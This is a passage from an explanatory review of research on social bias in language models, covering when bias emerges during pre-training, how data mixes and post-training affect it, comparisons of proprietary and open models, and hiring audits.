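Leaving out old text isn't enough to avoid the problem. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019. Yet in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. A model pre-trained on C4 also favored Jewish people over Arab people when it had to guess which of two people had done something good or bad. Dodge and colleagues didn't test whether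 training on different text would change the model's preference, so they didn't show that the text caused it.

### When the bias appears in training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens over time by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the training text.

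Their main tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

In the version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the score rose most sharply during the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. In a more closely tracked run, the score on CrowS-Pairs, one of the two benchmarks, rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. The model's general language ability also improved quickly over the same period. After that, the overall score changed little.

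Yahia and colleagues tested whether the bias came from the text by calculating PMI in samples of the models' own training data, counting words that appeared within 40 words of each other. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the unstereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped one. They checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more often where this difference was larger, allowing for how common the words were. The models showed no such relationship before training, but by step 2,000 it was clear in both families and on both benchmarks.

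This is what one would expect if models learned stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, but it is only a correlation. Texts that often link two words may also state the stereotype outright, and the method can't show whether the model learned from the word pairings or the explicit statements.

### What happens when developers change the text

If training text causes a model's bias, changing the text should change the bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of one billion parameters each that differed only in their mix of training data, and found no simple relationship between the mix and the bias. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points with one collection of text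 and lowered it by 1.85 points with another.

Mixing two collections also gave irregular results. The table shows scores on StereoSet, the other benchmark.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline (the rest is Dolma) | Bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten versions of a smaller model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Most of the differences in the table are about that size, and each mix had only one training run. Scores for single topics varied more. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19 points across the seeds, but that topic has only 72 pairs,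 so 14 changed answers can produce such a range.

Better experiments may find clearer effects, but for now a developer can't predict how biased a model will be from the planned mix of its training text. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar problem with image generators. A developer may want the share of women in generated pictures of a profession to match official employment figures. Training on pictures with that same share isn't enough to achieve this, and no known training method does so reliably.

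### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training changed the models' preferences only slightly, and in no consistent direction. The average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The average preference for stereotypes about race fell slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside these models by adding noise to the representation of the word that named a group, which removed the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal values one position at a time to see where the preference came back. Values from the model before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own values did, and values from the post-trained model also worked in the earlier one. Post-training had apparently left the mechanism behind the stereotype intact.

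They conclude that debiasing has to happen during pre-training to be effective. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the post-training they examined wasn't designed specifically to remove stereotypes, and none of the 25 data mixes was a dependable alternative.

The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the experiment with internal values had about 1.5 billion. The benchmarks have problems too. One StereoSet pair contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one, and it isn't obvious that preferring the sentence about the Asian player would harm anyone. More importantly, the probability a model gives a sentence doesn't directly measure what it will say or do when someone asks for help. Yahia and colleagues tried a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, but the smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick a particular answer letter regardless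 of the question. This can push the measured bias towards zero even when a model is very biased.

### Lower bias in proprietary models

Tests of model outputs give a different picture. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) examined 20 models that accept both images and text. Many such models refuse to answer direct questions about the people in a photograph, so the researchers instead attached a photograph of the supposed user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. An unbiased model should give the characters the same range of jobs whoever the user is.

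None of the models was free of bias. In their stories, characters were more often mechanics when the photograph showed a man and nurses when it showed a woman. But the four proprietary models, two versions each of GPT and Claude, were less biased than the 16 open ones. On a scale where 0 means no bias, they averaged 19.0 in the story task, and the open models averaged 29.3. The proprietary models also scored lower on exam questions (0.9 against 1.7), but the gap was small when the models explained technical terms (4.5 against 4.7).

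Chance, as well as bias, can raise a score above zero. If only ten stories feature a baker, chance alone will usually divide them unevenly between men and women. But this affects every model, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups of models.

Size and general ability didn't reliably explain the differences in scores either. Hirota and colleagues hypothesize that proprietary developers keep monitoring and correcting their models after release, but this is hard to test because the companies disclose so little about their data and training. Safety training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the open model Gemma 3 had some and often scored worse than models whose developers reported none.

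### Whether bias grows with each generation

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, they argue that models amplify human bias and that many biases have grown in later models. Their commentary reviews earlier experiments, including some of their own, and adds no new data. Their best example is a study of dialect in which several models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. But when the only clue to a speaker's race was their use of African American English, the same models assigned the speaker lower-status jobs and were more likely to recommend a conviction or a death sentence.

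They also argue that models do more than mirror their training data. In one experiment, models that repeatedly had to select people developed biases for and against invented groups, although the groups were equally good and no text about them existed. This resembles the police patrols that kept returning to the district with more records. Early luck can determine where a system looks next, so cleaner text wouldn't prevent such biases.

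The claim about generations is less convincing as a general rule. Hirota and colleagues' story task is also an indirect test, and their results include six pairs of older and newer models of the same kind.

| Older and newer model | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 26.3 → 14.5 | 21.2 → 16.8 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3 → 21.6 | 19.5 → 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 37.8 → 27.3 | 22.2 → 21.9 |
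| InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, 8B | 40.3 → 41.2 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, 14B | 37.6 → 48.0 | 24.5 → 26.5 |
| InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, 38B | 41.7 → 28.4 | 25.3 → 27.8 |

Gender bias and racial bias each fell in three pairs and rose in three. Some biases may well have grown in some families of models, but these figures don't show a general trend. They also end with GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

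### Hiring audits

In hiring, some models favour groups that employers have historically discriminated against. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than comparable White men. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

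In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had language models decide which job candidates to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men. The models' written reasoning contained no sign of this bias.

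A model discriminates if it prefers a résumé because of the name at the top, whichever group it prefers. But these results are hard to explain if a model simply repeats the associations in old text, because those associations would tend to count against women and Black people in many jobs.

### Why the results differ

Post-training may add a correction without removing the old association. For example, a model's associations might lower a Black candidate's score by three points, while post-training has taught it to add five points when it recognises that a candidate is Black. If the name reveals the candidate's race, the candidate gains two points overall. If the only clue is dialect, and the model treats it as a sign of poor education instead, the correction never applies and the candidate loses three points. A benchmark that compares sentence probabilities might detect only the association.

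A single model could then produce both the prejudice against dialect and the preference in hiring that Yahia and colleagues found. This is consistent with Marin-Llobet and colleagues' observation that alignment training (post-training meant to make a model act on human preferences and values) reduces open bias but not hidden bias. It doesn't explain why the two hiring audits produced conflicting results for Black men. The audits used different instructions and mostly different models, and Karvonen and Marks found that the instructions alone could create a gap.

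Developers may correct bias in the software around a model rather than in the model itself. Biderman and colleagues recall that when DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew mostly White men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI had its software quietly add words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. Tests of the product would have shown less bias even though the underlying model had not changed. Proprietary models may score better on bias tests partly because outsiders can test only the finished product.

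Some bias measures, unlike hiring audits, also don't show which group is favored. Hirota and colleagues' measure rises whenever the output differs between groups, so it would give the same score to a preference for women and an equally large preference for men.

Researchers could test whether post-training adds such a correction by giving the same model the same hiring task at each stage of training. They can already do this with OLMo 2. Employers are more likely to use proprietary models, and to test those, researchers would need the companies to share checkpoints from successive stages, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask them to do.

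What language models learn from unequal text matters partly because people copy the models they work with. In hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, participants who worked with a moderately biased system chose candidates from the racial group it favoured almost as often as the system did, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If such choices end up in company records and text on the web, later models will learn from them.
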